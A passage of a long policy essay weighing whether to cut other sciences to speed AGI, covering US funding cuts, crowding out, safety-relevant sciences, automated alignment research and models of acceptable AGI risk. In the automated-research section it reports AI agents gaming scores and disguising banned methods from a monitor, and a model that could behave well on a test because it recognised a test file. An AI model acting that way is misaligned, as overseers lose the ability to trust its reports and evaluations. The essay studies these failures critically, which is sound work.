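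Reducing the deficit is a less convincing explanation. The 2027 request would cut non-defence spending by $73 billion, as FASEB's *Washington Update* reports, but raise defence spending by about six times as much. The administration may still want smaller science budgets to offset part of that increase.

Officials also say that science needs reform. Kratsios told the House committee that fewer scientists were proposing groundbreaking ideas. Brian Stone, the NSF's acting head, promised a "portfolio approach" that earns the highest return on the agency's investments and uses AI to speed up discovery. He observed in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that industry and philanthropy play a growing part in basic research. *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers* (Nadworny, 2026) describes a similar shift from public to private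 funding.

This is closer to an argument about opportunity cost, because public money adds less where companies would have paid for the work anyway. It is a reasonable argument for leaving much of AI development to companies, but it applies poorly to most of the research under threat, because companies spend so little on basic research.

Officials most often cite competition with China as the reason to invest in AI. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, said in April that the United States must not fall behind. But a country can compete in AI without cutting other sciences if its research budget grows as quickly as China's. R&D World cites OECD figures showing that China's total R&D spending has grown by about 10% a year over the past decade and overtook America's in 2024, at $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion after adjusting for prices. These totals don't show how China divided the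 money among fields.

The NSF's decline also began before the current enthusiasm for AGI. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) found that the agency's 2026 budget buys about as much as its 2006 budget did and is about 14% below its 2020 peak. Congress repeatedly promised to double the agency's budget but never did.

### Did belief in AGI help to justify the cuts?

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the strongest case for a connection, arguing in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that speculation about AGI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE in January 2025, and Elon Musk led its effort to cut federal spending and staff. Farrell's post draws on *AI as Social Technology*, a paper he wrote with Cosma Shalizi.

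Farrell and Shalizi describe a view of government in which officials exist to carry out the leader's program and often get in the way. Someone who holds that view and also expects AGI soon can conclude that machines will do the officials' work more obediently, so firing people seems to do little harm. According to Farrell and Shalizi, DOGE did try to use language models for many different tasks, often very badly. The reasoning resembles the case for researchers postponing their own work until AGI can do it cheaply.

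FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that DOGE initiated grant terminations across the agency and that the White House also picked awards to cut. Over two years, the administration cancelled or paused more than $11 billion in federal research money for universities, according to Nadworny.

Farrell and Shalizi write that the cuts to government had many overlapping causes and that speculation about AGI isn't solely to blame. Farrell also says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, whose White House budget office drew up the cuts to the NSF, had been reading the online manifestos that influenced some of DOGE's admirers. His argument is mainly about replacing civil servants rather than scientists, and he doesn't identify an official who cancelled a grant because AGI would make the research unnecessary.

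The terminations also seem to have had other motives. FedScoop describes an effort to remove research related to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. An official who thinks a study is political propaganda would want to cancel it regardless of when AGI might arrive. Belief in AGI could still have made the cuts easier to accept. Donovan met people in Washington who saw little point in spending on problems they expected AI to solve soon, but his account doesn't show how many officials thought that way or whether they had any influence over the budget.

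### Are investors, researchers and chips leaving other sciences?

Private spending on AI could also be crowding out other sciences. AI companies received 53% of the world's venture capital in 2025, which left about $240 billion for all other startups, including those in biotechnology. But we can't tell from AI's share alone whether biotechnology lost money to it.

A field's share of venture capital can fall without the field losing any money. Suppose biotechnology companies raise $30 billion in each of two successive years, while investment in AI raises total venture capital from $300 billion to $500 billion. Biotechnology's share falls from 10% to 6%, but its funding is unchanged. If biotechnology companies raised less in the second year, AI might be the reason, but so might high interest rates or a series of failed drug trials. A company that uses AI to design drugs also counts as both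 a biotechnology company and an AI company.

Better evidence would come from investors who fund both AI and biotechnology. If they cut their biotechnology spending just after committing large sums to AI, while investors who specialise in biotechnology did not cut theirs, AI would be a likely cause. Until someone finds this pattern, AI's large share of venture capital is only a reason to suspect that it is drawing money away from other fields.

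It is also hard to tell whether AI companies are taking researchers that other sciences need. A physicist might leave a university because an AI company offers a much higher salary, or because her grant has ended and the company is hiring. She makes the same move either way, but only the first case is crowding out. In the second, she would be unemployed if AI companies weren't hiring.

There is plenty of evidence that universities have been pushing people out. Researchers told Nadworny about laboratories that had closed and colleagues who had lost their jobs. Many universities have shrunk or closed their doctoral programs, and fewer foreign students are enrolling, partly because of visa restrictions. In October, the government proposed charging foreign graduates up to $100,000 for a popular type of work visa.

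Even AI research at universities is short of money. Eric Yu, who works on AI at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that his computer science department had limited its recruitment to three graduate researchers, starting in 2024, because it lacked funding. Competition from AI companies for staff doesn't explain that limit. Such competition is probably real in subjects whose skills the companies want, such as statistics, but these examples don't measure it. One could measure it by comparing vacancies in those subjects with vacancies in equally well-funded subjects that AI companies ignore.

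The evidence of crowding out is strongest for computer equipment, because universities buy it in the same market as AI companies. The higher memory prices that Microsoft faces affect universities too. Suppose a university has a $1 million grant for new servers, and memory makes up a quarter of their cost. If the price of memory doubles, the same servers cost $1.25 million, so the university can buy only 80% as many even though its grant hasn't been cut.

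The loss depends on how much computing a field needs. Groups that model the climate or simulate molecules need a lot, while an ecologist who counts birds may hardly notice. Demand from AI can also help science over time by funding better chips and new factories. For now, though, Gil says the government itself has too little AI supercomputing capacity. The seven machines proposed for the national laboratories would help scientists who get time on them, but the government would also be competing for scarce equipment and paying for it with money from the Office of Science.

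## Does AGI need other sciences to be safe and beneficial?

Cutting funding for other sciences to pay for AGI could also make AGI less useful or more dangerous. People who raise this objection often combine three claims: that other sciences help build AGI, help make it safe, and turn its discoveries into things people can use. These claims need separate evidence because each would justify protecting different grants.

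### Does AGI still depend on the sciences it came from?

AI grew out of other sciences. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early learning machine, the perceptron, in the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, draws heavily on experiments on how animals learn. Physicists studying semiconductors at Bell Labs invented the transistor.

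We can judge whether AI still needs these sciences by asking what developers would lack if a field stopped work tomorrow. If every psychology department had closed in 2015, the language models of 2026 would probably be much the same, because most of the progress since then has come from engineering, more compute and AI research itself. Cutting botany would make no difference, but cutting optics or materials science could slow AGI because developers still want better chips every year. However, chip companies pay for much of that research themselves.

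Tom Griffiths, who studies cognition and AI at Princeton, told Riddle that cognitive scientists have to think about which technologies will matter in a few decades. He said that if the United States slows down now, people may not notice for several years, until a gap opens with other countries. This argument applies to building AGI only if AGI is a long way off.

Neuroscience could matter again sooner if today's methods stall. But a science that helps build AGI doesn't necessarily make it safer, and may bring AGI closer while the safety problems remain unsolved.

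### Which sciences could make AGI safer?

Neuroscientists learn what part of a brain does by recording its activity, stimulating it or studying people with damage to it. AI researchers do similar things to neural networks. In a study that Anthropic released in August 2026, AI agents used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, to make a model less likely to flatter its users. They then trained the model on the improved answers. Activation steering resembles brain stimulation, but the agents took it from AI research. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, AI researchers can also record every unit in a network and repeat an experiment thousands of times, so they may not need much help from neuroscience.

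Psychology has more to offer on human values. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter them instead of telling them the truth. To prevent this, developers need to know when people approve of things that aren't good for them, which psychologists have studied for much longer than AI companies.

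Mathematicians can use formal verification to prove that a program always obeys a stated rule. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $1,000 a day. Programmers can prove that the payment software will never exceed the limit, whatever requests the agent sends. They can't prove that an AI will never mislead a patient, because nobody knows how to state that rule mathematically. Verification is therefore most useful for the software around an AI system. OpenAI's release of formal proofs in October suggests that AI could supply many of the proofs.

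Social scientists study how people and institutions use AI. When Riddle asked researchers what the cuts to behavioural science would mean, Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, replied that AI's failures are "almost all at that human-AI intersection point." His examples were users' mental health, their attachment to chatbots, deepfakes, and whether people can trust AI output. "Almost all" is too strong, since a system that hid its aims from its developers would be dangerous however well they understood its users. But Culotta's examples are already common problems, and they keep changing as the products change. We can't learn from older research how years of talking to a chatbot affect a teenager, so studying this is one of the slow projects that should start before AGI arrives.

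AI safety researchers already use social science. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) include social bias among the failures they test for in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full report on Anthropic's study. They cite a 2004 experiment in which economists sent employers invented CVs to test whether they responded differently to names that sounded white or Black. Researchers could still use that experiment if funding for economics stopped, so it is better evidence that AI has benefited from past economics research than that it needs more.

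Biologists can protect people from engineered diseases. AGI could help someone design a dangerous virus, and even a developer whose own system was perfectly aligned would need protection from people using a different one. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection work whether a disease comes from a terrorist, an AI system or an animal, so the case for funding them now depends less on how AGI turns out than any other safety argument for funding another science. These defenses have to be ready before an outbreak begins, but in August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million.

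Another proposal is to make people cleverer first. In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, and suggested genetic engineering as one method. More capable researchers might find better ways to make AI safe, though some might choose to build AGI faster. But a child born in 2028 with the help of such methods would turn 25 in 2053, too late to help if AGI arrives in the next decade or two.

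Some sceptics would expect little from any of these fields yet. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, an unsigned newsletter post, argues that people in the 1890s could have done almost nothing to prevent accidents with nuclear bombs because they didn't know how the bombs would work, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. The post recommends spending no more than a few million dollars at first, to find out whether AGI is dangerous. The comparison with nuclear bombs is a fair warning about plans for a machine that nobody can describe. It is weaker now that researchers can test safety methods on real AI systems, and it doesn't apply to vaccines, which we know how to make.

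### From a discovery to something people can use

Sociologist Lori Peek, who worked on an earthquake warning system, told Riddle that the seismology was the easy part. People also had to sign up for the alerts and receive them, and the alerts had to tell them what to do. AGI might detect earthquakes better, but its warnings would save lives only if people acted on them.

People would also have to put AGI's discoveries to use. If it discovers a drug, for example, someone has to test it, build a factory for it and persuade patients to take it. This is a strong reason to have laboratories and skilled staff ready when AGI arrives, but a weaker reason to fund their current projects in particular, since a technician can learn to run a laboratory by working on many different projects.

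Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratory technicians, and AGI produces enough good ideas to keep 40,000 busy. If each technician can train one more every two years, the workforce doubles every two years and reaches 40,000 in four. If the country had already let half its technicians go, reaching 40,000 would take six years. Good laboratory robots would shorten both times, but building them would also take people and factories.

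Institutions also need to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. Such delays matter more when research moves faster. If events had moved ten times as fast during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

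MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that people can't just align AI and leave it to solve everything else. Some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help with them. Some solutions will also be possible only before then. For example, rivals may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will build AGI first. Law, economics and political science can all help, and none of this work needs to wait for a breakthrough in AI.

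### Which technology should come first?

Governments can sometimes make a dangerous technology safer by changing the order in which inventions arrive. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a profitable technology, but thought they could influence how fast it developed and what came before it. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

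In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders, using low-emission energy as their model. They want funders to favour technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. In climate policy, these could be a filter on a coal plant, a flood barrier and a solar panel, respectively. The method works only if people can predict which technologies will reduce risk and influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology is already spreading.

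The order of inventions can matter even if, as one objection holds, someone will eventually develop every possible technology. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, also discusses this objection. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a world in which people invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. Vaccination could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

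Sandberg also found that past attempts to ban technologies tended to succeed when the technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, and one authority could enforce the rules. AGI now needs enormous data centres, which makes it easier to control, but many companies and countries want it. A discovery about the brain that let people build AGI with much less compute would remove the one condition that favours control.

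Bostrom thought superintelligence should come early. He worried about nanotechnology, particularly tiny machines that could copy themselves and destroy the natural world. If those machines came first, people might wait years for a defence, whereas a superintelligence could help develop one quickly. But nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. He argued that people would have to face those dangers eventually, so they might as well get the benefits of superintelligence first.

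Someone who wants to move money to AGI can use the same argument about engineered diseases. The argument works only if the superintelligence is safe and its dangers would be about as great whenever it arrived. If people could use extra years to make it safer, having to face it eventually would not be a reason to face it soon.

Bostrom's principle also applies to AI safety, which should come before AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need 12 more years to learn how to make AGI safe, but AGI will arrive in ten. Extra money for other sciences could help or harm, depending on which kind of work it speeds up more:

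| Effect of the extra research | Safety work finished | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | year 12 | year 10 |
| Speeds up both by 20% | year 10 | year 8.3 |
| Speeds up safety by 30% and AGI by 5% | year 9.2 | year 9.5 |
| Speeds up safety by 5% and AGI by 30% | year 11.4 | year 7.7 |

The safety work is finished in time only in the third row. If everything speeds up equally, AGI still arrives before the safety work is done, so "science helps safety" is not a good enough reason to fund all of science. Neuroscience could belong in either of the last two rows. Bostrom expected attempts to copy a human brain in a computer to lead to new kinds of brain-inspired AI, perhaps before anyone had produced a faithful copy. Biology has the same problem, because research on how viruses spread can help people make both vaccines and weapons.

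A public funder therefore does better to choose particular defences to fund than to justify funding every science on safety grounds. It also has more influence over these defences than over when AGI arrives. Public money is such a small share of AI spending that withdrawing it would hardly delay AGI, but companies have little reason to prepare for a disease that may never appear. Nielsen (2024) argues that the values and institutions of a liberal society, especially its markets, need to favour safer technologies. For example, a government could promise to buy a vaccine before anyone needs it, so that a company could profit from developing it.

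### Could AI do the safety research itself?

If AI can do the safety research, the case for spending more on other sciences to make AGI safe is much weaker. Safety research has a serious shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas for alignment research than researchers to pursue them.

Chen and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far that AI can help with alignment research. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, giving in to users who try to get around safety rules, and cheating on a task to get a higher score. For each failure, four AI agents reviewed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. These five shared results while working for up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30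 minutes of training on one chip.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions for training. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

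gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100, it closes 30 of the 40 points to a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. The program combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

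The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and most of them also did well in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

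The team also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150.

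The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. But the agents still relied on human research. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The researchers tried this only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, AI safety research still depends on earlier work,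 but mostly on work by other AI researchers.

In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taking about 60 hours and using around 2,400 training examples. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This setup is closer to what developers would need if AI systems had to align their own successors. But it is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and because the early Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training.

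The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks, and the methods could have damaged abilities that the researchers didn't check. Anthropic's blog post on the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The full paper's title more accurately leaves out "reliably" and adds "well-characterized."

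A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a banned method from the reviewer. The study does not report any method from these attempts as a success. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may miss tricks that it would not recognise as cheating in its own work.

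### What must people know before they trust the results?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could produce convincing but wrong safety research without intending to deceive. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding whether a set of experiments proves that a new system is safe to release.

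In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they eventually gave up the idea because of new evidence. But a developer who wrongly believes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and may be unable to correct it afterwards.

AI's mistakes could also be harder to catch than people's. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent testing whether another model schemes against its developers names a file "scheming_test.py". The other model could see the name and behave well for the test.

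Even a large number of correct studies could mislead people. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Having AI agents work in teams could add to the problem. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

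Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures with existing benchmarks, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of going further. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. People can trust AI to reduce a known failure if they know that the benchmark measures it properly and that the AI hasn't cheated. To trust it with the whole problem, they would also have to know which failures to look for, whether good behaviour in tests will continue in real use, and how much the evidence depends on shared assumptions.

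Some of that knowledge can come from outside AI research. Psychologists have long experience checking whether a test measures what it's meant to, and have learned from studies that other researchers couldn't repeat. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from the methods engineers use to argue that a system is safe. They also cite medical research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too easily. This bias could become a serious problem for people who have to check thousands of AI-written papers.

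One proposal is to test AI on finished research projects that are too recent to be in its training data. An agent would receive the early notes and code and try to continue the work, and researchers would compare its conclusions with the known result. Another test would check whether non-experts with AI help can reach the right answer to problems that only experts can judge. Both tests need people who still do research well enough to know the answer, and the first needs a steady supply of new results that no AI system has seen.

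## Is earlier AGI worth the added risk?

The break-even calculation counted every day that AGI arrives sooner as a gain. But developers who build AGI sooner have less time for safety work, so an earlier AGI may be more likely to cause a catastrophe. How much extra risk is worth taking to get AGI a year sooner depends above all on whose lives count.

### Why delay looks costly

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. It seems to follow that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should speed up technology before doing anything else.

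Bostrom came to the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, bringing AGI forward by a year is worth an added risk of no more than one in a billion.

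That figure assumes that people who survive AGI will be safe for a very long time. If civilisation instead faced a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction every year, it would last about another 1,000 years on average, and lowering the risk from AGI by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten years.

AGI might also help to end those other dangers, as Bostrom argued about nanotechnology. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching a superintelligence with the risks people face while they wait. In this model, people should wait as long as another year would reduce the launch risk by more than that year's risk of extinction from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warned that selfish developers would accept larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not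 always make the world safer.

### If only people alive today count

Many people don't believe that never being born harms anyone. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that on such a view, we have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, which gives speed much more weight.

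The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar point without equations in *The costs of caution* (2023). She argued that if we would otherwise cure cancer in 2200, AI systems that can do researchers' work might let us cure it within years of their arrival. The people who die during a delay therefore count against it. Advocates of caution can reply that a catastrophe would deny the cures to everyone, not only to those who die during a delay.

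Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on the person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when:

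(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

He then asks how long people should wait for safety work to reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and each year of safety work cuts that chance by a tenth. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by five percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but each of them had a 50% chance of dying in the launch anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is only 1.25% of people. Once the risk has fallen to about 20%, another year lowers it by two points, but the expected loss is also 2%, so there is no more to gain by waiting.

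| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

*Best delay before launch in the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.*

Giving less weight to the distant future usually makes the best launch date for AGI later. If people discount each year by 3%, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a delay of 29 years instead of an immediate launch. The best date also varies by person. Someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who can wait for a safer one.

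A later version of the model gives more support for spending money to get AGI sooner. It assumes that safety work goes much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year would lower it to about 12% by the time AGI arrives. If developers could instead build AGI immediately and study it for 1.3 years before releasing it, the risk would fall to about 10%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then take their time before releasing it.

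But if competition leads developers to release AGI without the pause, the risk from early AGI stays at 20%. The rates of safety progress are also assumptions. Bostrom emphasises that the paper doesn't support any particular policy, and lists ways a badly planned pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programs.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration despite those caveats. A reply, apparently by Bostrom, said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations,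 because he is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

AGI might make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the first year of AI is worth the risk. If the risk were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and people should not use the AI at all.

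As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Jones represents this with a standard formula for the well-being that a person gets from consuming an amount *c*:

well-being = constant + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, economists replace the second term with the logarithm of *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

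In both cases, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people either accept a one-off risk of extinction or do without AI:

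| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

*Largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting, according to Jones.*

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because well-being has a fixed maximum. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk a great deal, because people are then trading one risk of death for another, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income.

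Discoveries that mainly make people richer are therefore a weak reason to accept the dangers of AGI. New medicines are a much stronger reason, but medicine is the field AGI can speed up least, because it depends on clinical trials and slow experiments.

In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 argument favors caution because he compares getting a technology now with getting it later, whereas Jones compares having it with never having it.

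### What is one year worth?

A funder who pays for speed is choosing between earlier and later AGI, so limits such as 97% or 29% are much too generous. Suppose the money brings AGI forward by exactly one year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die in a year. If AGI would put an end to all deaths, having it a year sooner saves 62 million people. An added risk *x* of killing everyone costs *x* × 8.2 billion lives, so the extra year is worthwhile if:

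*x* < 62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76%

Slow delivery of AGI's cures wouldn't change this total much, because the whole process would start a year earlier.

The limit on acceptable added risk is far lower if AGI achieves less. Suppose it eventually prevents one death in ten and gives each of those people ten more years. Getting AGI a year earlier would then add 62 million years of life. A catastrophe would cost 328 billion years of life, an average of 40 years for each of 8.2 billion people.

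| Who counts, and what AGI does | Largest added risk that one year is worth |
|---|---|
| People alive now; AGI ends all deaths | 1 in 130 |
| People alive now; AGI prevents a tenth of deaths and adds ten years to each of those lives | 1 in 5,300 |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | 1 in a billion |

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would cut this to 4.5%. Skipping that year adds half a percentage point to the risk, or 1 in 200. That increase is acceptable in the first row, but about 26 times too high in the second.

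This example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's model. Its death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the model mainly overstates the harm of short delays. If safety work cut the risk by a tenth each year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 7% at the actual death rate, rather than 20% at the model's rate.

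### Faster science can also be dangerous

Other sciences carry risks too. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2024), Matt Clancy weighs the health and income that science brings against the chance that it will help someone cause an engineered pandemic. He estimates the benefits from historical trends and the dangers from a large forecasting tournament.

The returns to science are strongly positive if he leaves out the remote possibility that such a pandemic ends civilisation. When he includes it, the answer depends on how much the long-term future matters and on whose forecasts he uses. The tournament's biology experts and its most accurate general forecasters disagreed widely about the danger.

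A funder comparing AGI with biology should count the risks of both. Moving money from a vaccine program to AGI could increase the risks from both pandemics and AGI, while moving it from research that makes viruses more infectious could reduce the risk of a pandemic. The principle of differential technological development, which favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, applies to biology as well as AI.

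### Would safety be a better use of the money?

GATE, the model behind the $25 trillion budget, left out harm from AI. Charles Jones (2025) addresses this harm in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

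Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even if we give no weight to future generations, depending on how effective the spending is. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

Spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years to reduce AI risk would come to $85,000 per person. To be worth the cost, it would have to remove 85% of a 1% risk. Jones's central assumption is that half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a year's GDP, the same $85,000 per person, would remove half of the rest. That would cut a 1% risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. If the risk were 5%, the same spending would be worth $125,000, more than it costs. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI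 researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Optimal spending is even higher in his full model. In the central case, with a 1% risk, it is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across ten million runs with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although optimal spending is zero in a third of the runs.

These results look too high for the model's own inputs. In the central case, the spending comes to about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be that the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life in single years of consumption. The simpler argument for 5% doesn't have this problem, but it holds only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective.

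A commenter on *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) worried that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety might make matters worse. As evidence of how hard the problem is, the commenter pointed out that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

A budget the size of the NSF's would need to reduce risk only modestly to do more good on AI safety than on reaching AGI sooner. At the industry's current rate of growth, the NSF's $8.75 billion a year would bring AGI less than four days closer. Even if AGI ended all deaths, that would save at most 680,000 people. Safety spending would have the same expected benefit if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.008 percentage points.

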